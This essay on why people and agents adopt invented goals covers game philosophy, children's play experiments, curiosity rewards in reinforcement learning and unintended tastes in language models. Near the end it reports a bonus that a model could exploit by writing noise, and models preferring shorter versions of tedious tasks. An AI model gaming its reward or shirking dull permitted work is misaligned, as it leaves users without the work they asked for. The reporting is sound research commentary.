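The philosopher Bernard Suits (1967), in *What Is a Game?*, looked for what sets games apart from work. People at work normally choose the most efficient way of reaching a goal. Golfers also pursue their goal as efficiently as they can, but that goal is to get the ball in the hole with as few strokes as possible. They seem inefficient only if the goal is taken to be getting the ball in the hole, since they could simply drop it in. The rules are therefore part of the goal, and a golfer who lies about his score hasn't won, even if he takes home the trophy.

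Rules limit people outside games as well. Suits imagines someone who tries to save a colleague from a murderer but refuses to kill the murderer. Nobody would call this a game, because the rescuer has a moral reason for the restriction. A high jumper, by contrast, refuses to use a ladder only because climbing one isn't high-jumping. Suits concludes that playing a game means trying to bring about some state of affairs by the means the rules allow, where the rules exclude other possible means and the player accepts them just to make the activity possible. Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* quotes Suits's later, shorter definition of playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

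On this account, the hopping child wants to reach the far side of the hall, to get there using only the white tiles, and to spend the time hopping, so she would turn down an offer to carry her across. Suits describes a similar case, in which a man in a maze wants to find his own way out and so declines a lift from a friend in a helicopter.

### Wanting to win until the game is over

In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. Achievement players want the win itself, or the money or honour that comes with it. Striving players adopt the goal of winning so that they can experience the struggle. The same person can have both reasons, like a poker player who enjoys the contest and also wants the money.

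Nguyen plays racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. He tries hard to win every game, but if a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he might refuse them, because the games would become one-sided. Someone who wanted to win as often as possible would accept. Nguyen also points to what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players have the most fun when they all fall over, but the fall is funny only if they were really trying to keep their balance.

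A wish to win can come and go within an evening. Some friends open a new board game and read that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them has ever cared about green tokens, but they soon try hard to collect them, and they stop caring when the game is over. Nguyen calls such goals disposable ends. His description fits the psychological evidence, reviewed in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023), that setting a goal changes what a person treats as a reward.

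Nguyen argues that the friends really want the tokens and do not just make believe that they do. His example of make-believe is children pretending that tree stumps are bears. If the children really wanted to escape from bears, they would leave the forest, but they run towards more stumps because they enjoy being scared. A chess player's wish to win, by contrast, directs her moves, and she may train for it between games.

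A player who wants a good struggle has to forget, for a while, that this is why she is playing. If she kept it in mind, she would put off an easy win to make the game last. Nguyen mentions a ten-year-old who did something like this at Monopoly, giving his father money whenever his father was about to lose so that he could bankrupt him again. Most players can lose themselves in a game and still stop if a fire alarm goes off or nobody is having fun.

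In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, Camp thinks that games are less special than Nguyen makes them out to be. She points out that people acquire ends for ulterior reasons outside games too, since they often take up knitting or kickboxing for health or company. She also doubts that people have selves as stable as Nguyen's account requires, which makes games look riskier. If she is right, players may not always find it easy to give up a goal they adopted for an evening.

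### Children who take the long way round

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether children make things harder for themselves when they play. In their first experiment, 24 children watched three stories in which two characters did the same task, one of them in a roundabout way. In one story, one character ran straight to a box for a key, while the other hopped there in a spiral. When asked who was playing, 14 children chose the roundabout character in all three stories, and another nine did so in two.

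In the second experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds fetched things themselves. In one room, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path of dots on the carpet. In another, some pencils were in a cup on a low desk and others were stuck high on the wall. The experimenter asked each child to help her by fetching one of these things, and to "play a game" to get the other. Of the 38 children, 31 did it the easy way when they were helping, but 25 made it harder when they were playing.

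The contrast was clearest with the stickers. All 19 children who were helping went straight to the box, but 12 of the 19 who were playing went the long way round. One of them circled the spiral five times, and another walked it backwards. The pencil result could be due to chance, because seven of the 19 helpers also reached for the pencils on the wall.

Children who chose a harder task then did it efficiently. Eleven of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers kept to the spiral, and every child who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour conditionally rational, meaning it makes sense given the goal the child has set.

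The helpers might have been efficient only because somebody else wanted the pencil, so in the third experiment children searched for something they could use themselves, such as a ball to roll down a toy ramp. The ball was either in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of 12 drawers on the other, so it made sense to check the single drawer first. Other children looked for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Among 40 four- and five-year-olds, nine began with the larger set when they needed the object, and 24 chose it for a game of hide-and-seek. In a repeat with another 40, the numbers were 10 and 30. Most of the children could say which search would be easier. Three-year-olds mostly chose the larger set both times and could not reliably say which was easier.

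It is less certain that the older children were looking for difficulty. In the first group, 24 out of 40 is close enough to half that they may have stopped caring which search was easier. A toy with eight buttons may also be more fun than one with two. Chu and Schulz answer that children who just found the larger set more exciting would have chosen it both times, but a child in a hurry to see a puppet dance might well pass up the more exciting toy. The experimenter also told the children to play, so they may have been showing what they thought a game was.

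### Why invent a problem?

Few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. Chu and Schulz suggest that the pleasure of difficulty in games may come from choosing it oneself, or more generally from changing what counts as a cost or a reward. They predict, but have not tested, that a child would run faster for 30 "balloop points", which are worth nothing, than for a part needed to make a toy work.

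They also propose that inventing problems helps people think. A child who always explored where she expected to learn most would miss anything she had no reason to expect. If she sets herself an odd goal, she has to make plans she would not otherwise have needed, and some may be useful later. Play would then be rewarding because it makes people think, even when it teaches them nothing about the world.

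Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, extend the proposal to foolish and even unachievable goals. A goal contains information that helps people judge their ideas, because they can ask whether a plan would achieve it. Someone who wanted to build a ladder to the moon, for example, would soon have to think about how much weight a ladder can bear. Other people can use the ideas without sharing the goal that led to them.

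This is a plausible account of what invented goals are good for, but the experiments with stickers and drawers don't test it, because nobody measured whether the children thought better afterwards. Researchers could test it by letting some children set their own obstacles while others do the same tasks directly, then giving both groups an unfamiliar problem. Chu and Schulz accept that some play may be a by-product. For instance, dolphins that blow nets of bubbles to catch fish may go on blowing bubbles when there are no fish.

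### Ninety-eight games in a virtual bedroom

Adults invent goals just as readily. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) showed people a virtual child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each person to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants could explore the room first, then try out their game and revise it. According to the 2024 preprint, they received $10, plus $2 if the game met the requirements, and took about 44 minutes on average. The team excluded games that were unclear or broke the requirements, leaving 98 to study.

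The researchers then translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it, and some also specify how to arrange the room or when the game ends. In one game, the player throws a ball at a wall and gets a point for catching or touching it after it bounces back. The program for a game like this describes a sequence in which the player holds a ball, the ball moves through the air and touches the wall, and the player touches it again. The team calls the programs reward-producing because a computer can check a recording of somebody's play against the sequence and award a point for each match.

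With the games in this form, the team counted their parts and found 126 different structures, such as "the player holds an object". The five most common made up almost half of all occurrences, but 63 structures appeared only once. People evidently built unusual games largely out of familiar parts. They also kept to what was physically sensible. Several people included throwing blocks in their games, but nobody asked a player to stack balls.

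To generate new games, the team first needed a way to score how human-like a program was. It described each program by 89 numbers, or features, which record such things as its length and whether its parts have anything to do with one another. The score is a weighted sum of the features:

*f*(*g*) = *θ* · *φ*(*g*)

Here *φ*(*g*) is the list of features of game *g*, and *θ* is the list of weights. To find the weights, the team made many damaged copies of the human games by replacing random parts of their programs, then had a computer adjust the weights until the originals scored well above the copies. Suppose the only features were whether the game uses every object it mentions (1 or 0), with a weight of 2, and the share of its steps that a player could carry out, with a weight of 3. An original game with values of 1 and 0.9 would score 2 + 2.7 = 4.7, while a damaged copy with values of 0 and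 0.5 would score 1.5.

The game-making program keeps an archive divided into niches for different kinds of game. It picks a game from the archive at random, changes part of it or combines it with another, and finds the niche where the result belongs. It keeps the new game if that niche is empty or if the new game scores higher than the one already there. This prevents one successful kind of game from crowding out the rest. Half of the 2,000 games the team reported scored higher than the median human-made game.

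A hundred other people then rated a mixture of human and computer-made games without knowing which were which. If a computer-made game came from a niche that also contained a human game, the judges rated it about as fun, creative and human-like as the human-made ones. They found computer-made games from niches that no participant had used less human-like, less fun and harder to understand. Some combined throwing golf balls with stacking blocks for no obvious reason.

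Despite the first result, there may have been a difference in human-likeness. The judges often disagreed with one another, and the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a gap half as large as the one between human games and those from unused niches. The judges expected higher-scoring games to be more fun but found them less creative. The scoring system seems to favour typical games, which makes it a poor guide to the strangest goals that people invent.

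The study also provides little evidence about people's desire to achieve the goals they invent. The computer produces descriptions of goals without wanting to achieve any of them, and the participants invented games for money. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they left out higher-level motives, such as curiosity or an interest in novelty, that might lead someone to choose one goal over another.

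### New goals or new objects?

One reason to call these goals new is that nobody's ancestors had more children because they wanted green tokens. The number of such goals is also unlimited, since people can always recombine the parts of old games or add new ones. In *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, Chu argues that the diversity of goals, even among adults, distinguishes human play from that of other animals. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. Knowing everything about the drives that natural selection produced would not have helped anyone predict this goal.

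But people may pursue new goals for old reasons. Someone collecting green tokens, like a tennis player, may want company, status or a feeling of competence. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes that people could in principle create new objectives by following a higher-order objective that concerns their own state instead of an outside task. His example is expected prediction error, roughly how wrong a person expects her predictions to be. Someone with such a motive could keep taking up new goals throughout her life while the motive stayed the same.

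Most game goals also fail the test of persistence, since the friends stop pursuing the tokens as soon as the game stops being fun. Nguyen's striving players want to win only because they want the struggle. Their wish to win is real and guides their play, but it lasts only as long as it serves another purpose. It is therefore best to treat this wish as a temporary new object of older drives, probably including the drive to play.

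### When a game takes over a life

Some people pursue a game's goal for much of their lives. A chess professional may have trained nearly every day since childhood and arranged her schooling, travel and friendships around the game. Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and some have spent years trying to take a fraction of a second off a record. Suits invented an extreme case, a golfer called George who plays so much that his wife and six children are destitute. George knows this but doesn't see it as a reason to stop. Suits used him to argue that golf can be the most important thing in someone's life and still be a game.

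Winning brings chess professionals money and rank, which makes them less convincing as evidence of a new goal. In Nguyen's terms, they are at least partly achievement players. Speedrunners usually earn little or nothing, but a record still brings admiration from other runners. When someone finds a bug that lets players skip most of a game, speedrunners often keep a separate category that bans the trick, which suggests that they value a particular way of playing as well as admiration and a fast time.

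A player driven by one of the old motives should lose interest when the game no longer satisfies it. If she plays for status, she should stop when nobody is watching. If she plays for company, she should stop when her friends leave, and if she plays to feel competent, her interest should fade once she can no longer improve. Many club players carry on for decades after their results start to decline, but they may come for the company. The player most likely to have a novel goal would be an ageing one who keeps playing alone against a computer even as she gets steadily worse, and who doesn't want to switch to another pastime such as crosswords.

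A sceptic could still say that this player enjoys thinking, and that if Chu and Schulz are right about what play is for, this pleasure may itself have evolved. His attachment to chess would then be an evolved liking applied to something new, like a craving for cheesecake. This probably describes most lifelong players. It fits someone like George less well, because he gives up almost everything else for golf, and a general liking for challenges doesn't explain why he won't look for another challenge that would leave his children enough to eat.

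## Artificial agents rewarded for curiosity

Researchers can't rerun human evolution with different desires to see which leave the most descendants, but they can do something similar with simple computer programs, because they can choose what a program is trained to pursue separately from how they measure its success. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, gets a number called a reward after each one, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Designers usually reward exactly what they want the agent to achieve, but they can also add an intrinsic reward, which is given for something other than success at the task, such as novelty or learning.

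### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which rewards evolution would favour. (This is Satinder Singh, a computer scientist, not the Manvir Singh who wrote about the Northern Aché.) They gave each agent a fitness score in place of reproductive success, let it learn from a reward that could be something else, and looked for

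best *r* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *r* is a reward function, a rule that turns the agent's situation into a number. The history *h* is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the agent's resulting fitness. E is the average over many lives in different worlds, and arg max picks the reward function with the highest average. One candidate rewards fitness itself, so the function picked cannot do worse than that one. The team wanted to know whether any other candidate does better.

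*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes an earlier experiment in which agents moved around a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added a point to fitness and drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 at each step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, however, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

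Another world had food in closed boxes, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it just after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave slightly more reward for opening a box than for doing nothing. Agents with this reward ran back and forth opening empty boxes, much as young rats wrestle long before they mate, and already knew where to go when the food arrived. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point and did not live long enough to catch up.

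The largest difference came from a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. After each meal a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors, and the agent could not see it without standing on it. The winning reward was

*r* = 0.147*s* + 0.989(1 − 1/*c*)

where *s* is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. An action it took two steps ago earns a bonus of 0.49, and one it took 20 steps ago earns 0.94. The weight on novelty is almost seven times the weight on eating. Over 10,000 steps, agents with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one. These last agents expected to find food where they had found it before, so they got stuck and stopped searching.

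In all three worlds the extra reward is a proxy goal, like the taste for sweetness. If someone moved the box-openers to a world where the boxes were always empty, they would presumably keep opening them, and the proxy would be detached from fitness. The experiments are good evidence that selection can favour a liking for play or exploration even when fitness depends only on meals. The experiments could hardly have produced a novel goal, because the search ranked every reward by fitness. The researchers also chose what a reward could depend on, so the search could find a liking for novelty in the corridors only because they had included novelty.

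### Why fitness itself lost

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) traced the difference to the agents' limitations. The researchers used the same three corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm could be up to eight steps away, so an agent that planned fewer than eight steps ahead sometimes could not foresee a meal. A reward for eating then gave it no guidance, but a reward for novelty kept it moving to new places. In some cases, the best reward improved the agent's performance as much as planning two steps further ahead.

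The bonus made no difference at a planning depth of eight or more, where the agent did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. It also made no difference at a depth of zero, where the agent did not plan and moved at random. Sorg and his colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a goal different from its designer's. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, similarly concluded that people who fully understood how the world works would leave more descendants if they wanted as many as possible than if they wanted food and sex.

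In another of Sorg and colleagues' worlds, the agent had a different limitation and needed a different reward. It could not tell two squares in a dark room apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward mostly discouraged the agent from seeking surprises. It heavily penalised places where the agent's predictions had recently been wrong, although it also included a small bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried. Agents with this reward walked around the room and ate 0.090 worms per step.

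Trying out thousands of rewards is practical only in tiny worlds. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes that this search does not scale and that Sorg later devised a method that does. Most researchers who wanted curious agents chose the reward themselves.

### Rewarding surprise

The simplest way to make an agent curious is to reward it for being surprised. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the reward

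*r* = −log *p*(*φ*(*x*′) | *x*, *a*)

where *x* is what the agent sees now, *a* is its action, *x*′ is what it sees next and *φ*(*x*′) is a simplified description of that next image. The agent has a predictor that assigns a probability *p* to what comes next. If the predictor gave it a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 0.1, and if it gave it only 0.01, the reward is about 4.6. In practice the team used the squared difference between the predicted and actual descriptions, which has the same effect. The predictor learns all the time, so familiar places gradually stop being rewarding.

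The team tried this in 54 environments, mostly old Atari video games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. One version of the curious agent scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and the patterns become harder to predict as more bricks are broken. The agent also avoided losing, because a lost game starts again from a screen it has seen many times. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually grew so long that the game program broke down.

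Good scores were a side effect of curiosity in these games, and in a few games curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity usually works because designers arrange games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. If so, the agents' success shows more about what people enjoy in games than about how useful curiosity is elsewhere.

Rewarding surprise also has a well-known flaw, the noisy television problem. Suppose an agent finds a television that switches to one of 30 channels at random whenever it presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can give each channel a probability of only 1/30, so every press gives a reward of log 30, or about 3.4, for as long as the agent keeps pressing. A corridor that the agent has learned to predict gives almost no reward, so the agent should prefer to stay at the television.

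The flaw had not appeared in the ordinary games, so Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the reward every time, while agents without curiosity never found it. With the television, learning was drastically slower, although some agents eventually reached the reward reliably. The television triggered the agents' internal reward for curiosity without teaching them anything useful, much as artificial sweetener tastes sweet without supplying the energy of sugar.

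### Rewarding progress

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had built agents rewarded for prediction errors in 1990, and pointed out the problem with noise the following year. His solution was to reward an agent for getting better at predicting. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, expresses this in terms of data compression, because anyone who can predict part of a record can store it in fewer bits. The reward is

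*r* = *C*(old, *h*) − *C*(new, *h*)

where *h* is now everything the agent has observed so far, and *C* is the number of bits it needs to store *h* with its old or new method of compression. If learning reduces a record from 1,000 bits to 940, the reward is 60. Random images earn nothing because no method compresses them, and a dark room earns nothing because the agent can already predict it perfectly. This agent would soon tire of the noisy television.

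Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains art, music and humour. He calls something beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it in few bits, and interesting while the observer is still finding ways to shorten the description. A song that someone has just heard ten times is boring, and so is one too strange to make sense of. The most interesting song has a pattern that the listener can learn quickly. A joke connects familiar ideas so that they are simpler to describe together than separately. When Schmidhuber learned to juggle as an adult, he noticed himself grinning in the mirror whenever he improved.

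On this theory, the pleasure of art is a by-product of a drive to learn. This explains well why tastes change with experience and why people who have studied Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more. It explains less well why someone still loves a hymn after forty years, when they can hardly be learning anything more from it. Schmidhuber attributes some such pleasures to memories, for example of a first kiss, and excludes them from his theory. But old favourites are much of what people listen to, so a theory of music that excludes them is incomplete. He also suggests a good test, which is to ask people to rate their enjoyment while they learn to predict a sequence and see whether enjoyment peaks when they are improving fastest.

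Rewarding learning progress has held up well as a method for building agents. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that agents rewarded for learning progress explored more efficiently than agents rewarded for prediction error, and did not get stuck on noise.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Recent work has applied these ideas to language models, the systems behind chatbots. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, it tends to settle into a few ways of reasoning. *Count Counts* (2025) adds a bonus for lines of reasoning the model has rarely produced, and reports significantly better results on difficult reasoning tests. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a bonus for steps to which the model assigned a low probability, because its answers may otherwise become too similar during training.

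*CDE* (2025) also rewards a model for answers to which it assigns a low probability, but limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward. Without the limit, the model could earn the bonus by writing strange and inaccurate answers, much as a curious agent can earn reward by watching a noisy television, except that the model would produce the noise itself.

In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, object to calling such methods curiosity. A bonus for surprising answers measures the model's uncertainty about its own words, which may have little to do with what it knows about the world. They would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its surroundings will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions that help it do so, and keeps what it has learned. An agent that also chooses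 its own questions would have the most open-ended kind of curiosity. They argue that current language-model agents do not meet these conditions, because a model's internal settings stay fixed while it works, but they leave open whether a model could do some of this learning within the text it is processing.

A curiosity bonus applies only during training, and better test scores do not show whether the model seeks out new things afterwards. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by comparing five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Nobody was paid extra for learning the recipes, and a player who had found one could keep brewing the same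 potion.

People gradually explored and learned, and differed a good deal in which potions they chose. Most of the models either kept using one recipe they had found or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. Telling models to reason step by step or to answer as a student would made little difference. The result suggests that a model can be good at many tasks without having human curiosity, though newer models may behave differently. The human players, many of them students, may also have tried several potions because they thought the experimenters expected it.

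### Investigating without curiosity

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that there is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to be curious the way people are. They agree that any capable mind has to investigate things, but it can do so by working out how useful the information would be. Suppose food worth 10 points is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and an agent can open only one. It gets 5 points on average if it guesses, and 10 if it checks first which box has the food. Checking is therefore worth up to 5 points to the agent, whether or not it enjoys finding out.

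Curiosity can lead people to discoveries whose value nobody could have calculated, such as treasure under an odd patch of soil. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could notice that such investigations have sometimes been useful and adopt a policy of checking odd things when doing so takes little effort. It would then have no reason to give itself a love of discovery. They compare adding that love to taking a pill that makes opening car doors delightful, which would not help with the shopping.

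They say the same about boredom and humour, and reject the claim that an AI would value beauty because beauty helps mathematicians make discoveries. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might spend a million years trying different kinds, then eat the best one for ever without getting bored.

The corridor experiments support Sorg and colleagues' main point. When the agent could not see the worm, it ate 0.075 worms per step with the best reward they found. A more capable agent, which kept track of the places it had checked since its last meal and planned accordingly, ate 0.115 worms per step without any bonus for novelty. It explored because that was how to find food. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a practical example, an agent that operates phone apps and looks up information when it is uncertain about an unfamiliar one. The paper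 calls this curiosity, but the agent looks things up only to complete its task.

The experiments give less support to the idea that real AI systems will do without such drives. Even a very capable system has limited time and knowledge, and the real world is much harder to predict than three corridors. Schmidhuber agrees that an ideal learner could discover whether curiosity is useful, but recommends building it into limited learners because they would take too long to find this out. Training could therefore favour systems that value exploration for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this possibility, and add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own exploratory instincts.

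They also suggest that an AI with such a drive might later replace it with calculation, which would be more efficient. This seems to conflict with their argument that an AI that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness instead, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued exploring for its own sake would have a reason to keep that drive. A footnote makes an exception for AIs that prefer to investigate in an emotional way.

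Their claim that an AI's drives would not match human ones is better supported. The rewards that worked best in the experiments depended on the world and on what the agent could not do. They included a dislike of thirst, a liking for half-open boxes and an aversion to confusing rooms. Even if Schmidhuber is right about beauty, what an observer finds beautiful depends on what it already knows and how it learns. The digits of π look random to most people, but a short program can produce all of them, so a machine that discovered the program might find them beautiful.

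## Unintended tastes in language models

Developers add a curiosity bonus on purpose, but language models also pick up tastes that nobody intended. A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well. An odd taste could come from human writing, a reward that favoured something its designers hadn't noticed, or both.

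### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such taste to its source. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

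GPT-5.4, a few months later, mentioned goblins even more, mostly when users had chosen ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which came with instructions to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response in other settings.

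The instructions explained part of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with either word. The designers wanted playful language, and a goblin metaphor is an easy way to sound playful.

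This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning does not reliably confine a habit to the setting where it was rewarded. Developers also reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, so a habit can spread by copying, as songs do. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

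This explanation is convincing, although some other cause could have produced the rise in both settings. OpenAI could settle the question by training a model without the Nerdy reward and checking whether mentions of goblins still increased, but it does not report doing so.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality. *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking about gremlins and goblins* (2026) quotes GPT-5.5's advice on camera equipment for anyone who wants "filthy neon sparkle goblin mode".

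As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction banned mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", and appeared twice in the prompt. There seem to be no published counts of such mentions for later OpenAI models, so it is unclear whether the changes to training worked.

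The goblins are a clear case of training rewarding something by mistake. Models presumably learned to associate goblins with playful nerds from human writing, but that doesn't explain why the word became so much more common with each new model. Unlike natural selection, training uses a score that developers hope will measure what they want. Judged by the score, a liking for goblins would be a working proxy, like a forager's taste for honey. But it would be a spurious goal, if it is a goal at all, given what OpenAI wanted.

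### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report released with the model by its maker, Anthropic) describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given little prompting beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence.

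The copies of the model then thanked each other profusely and became more and more spiritual. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with some Sanskrit, strings of emoji or empty messages that stood for silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the copies used the word "consciousness" an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points. It had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

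In automated safety tests that gave Claude a task or a role, about 13 per cent of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and dead drops, and ended with "The gateless gate stands open."

The most plausible explanation is that each copy amplified the other. Jake Eaton, interviewing the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, called it "some sort of feedback loop". *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares it to having an AI copy a picture repeatedly, each time from the previous copy, which usually ends in a caricature. A small bias can have a large effect if it compounds. If each reply were 10 per cent more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. Human users normally interrupt this process by changing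 the subject or asking for something.

Feedback explains why the conversations escalated, but not why they moved towards Buddhism rather than another subject. Claude probably picked up that direction from human writing, since people who write about consciousness and gratitude often go on to write about meditation and the oneness of things. Training probably made Claude more likely to follow it by making Claude warm, agreeable and interested in ideas. The pattern is therefore best classed as a product of both human text and training. Anthropic presumably meant to reward warmth, but nobody meant to reward the effect it would have when two warm speakers talked for 30 turns.

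Conversations between later models ended differently. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. The bliss pattern appeared in 32 per cent of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. With Claude Opus 4.6, 57 per cent of conversations dwindled to exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55 per cent ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

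The topics also changed, with consciousness the main topic in 72 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 but in fewer than 5 per cent with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on its uncertainty about its own experiences. Anthropic estimated which training examples had most influenced such expressions of uncertainty, and many were written to shape Claude's character and dealt with whether models are conscious. This supports the idea that training influences which topics a conversation drifts towards.

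Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on task preferences but none on conversations between copies. Each generation of models drifted towards something different, which suggests that the drift is general but its direction depends on details of training. The later and more capable models did not show more spiritual bliss, as they should have if capable language models naturally tended towards it.

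### What models choose to do

Experiments that offer models a choice are more informative than conversations, which can drift somewhere neither speaker chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten developers pairs of tasks. Each model had to name the task it preferred and then start it, because people often don't choose what they say they would, and the same might be true of models.

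In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one exactly twice as long as the other. For example, a model might choose between alphabetizing 20 words and alphabetizing 40. Half of the tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and half were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Each model made 900 choices. When the team compared tasks that needed answers of similar length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. More capable models tended to show a larger difference.

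Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, and point out that developers have no commercial reason to encourage it, since many customers want AI to do their dull work. However, all the tedious tasks had right answers, unlike the creative ones, so a model trained to avoid mistakes might prefer 20 conversions to 40 because there are fewer to get wrong. Researchers could separate the two explanations by including tasks that are dull but impossible to get wrong, such as copying out the same word.

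The second experiment was about which questions models like to answer. The team took 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories. It then let models write whatever they liked and used a language model to devise 20 questions that would elicit similar writing, which it called leisure questions. Every model chose between questions from different categories 900 times. The team turned the choices into Elo scores, a scale used to rank chess players, on which the probability of choosing one option over another is

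*P* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the first option's score minus the second's. With equal scores the probability is 50 per cent, and with a lead of 600 points it is about 97 per cent. Nearly every model liked leisure questions best, often by hundreds of points. Requests for ethical judgements or recommendations did badly with all 20 models.

The preference for leisure may be partly an artefact. Only the leisure questions in the main comparison were written by a language model, and Wang and colleagues found that models prefer well-written questions. A fairer comparison would have a language model rewrite the Quora questions too.

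When the models could write about anything, they mostly wrote in the same way. Another model labelled 84 per cent of their 400 essays as contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention. The models differed more when they had "free time" with web search and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

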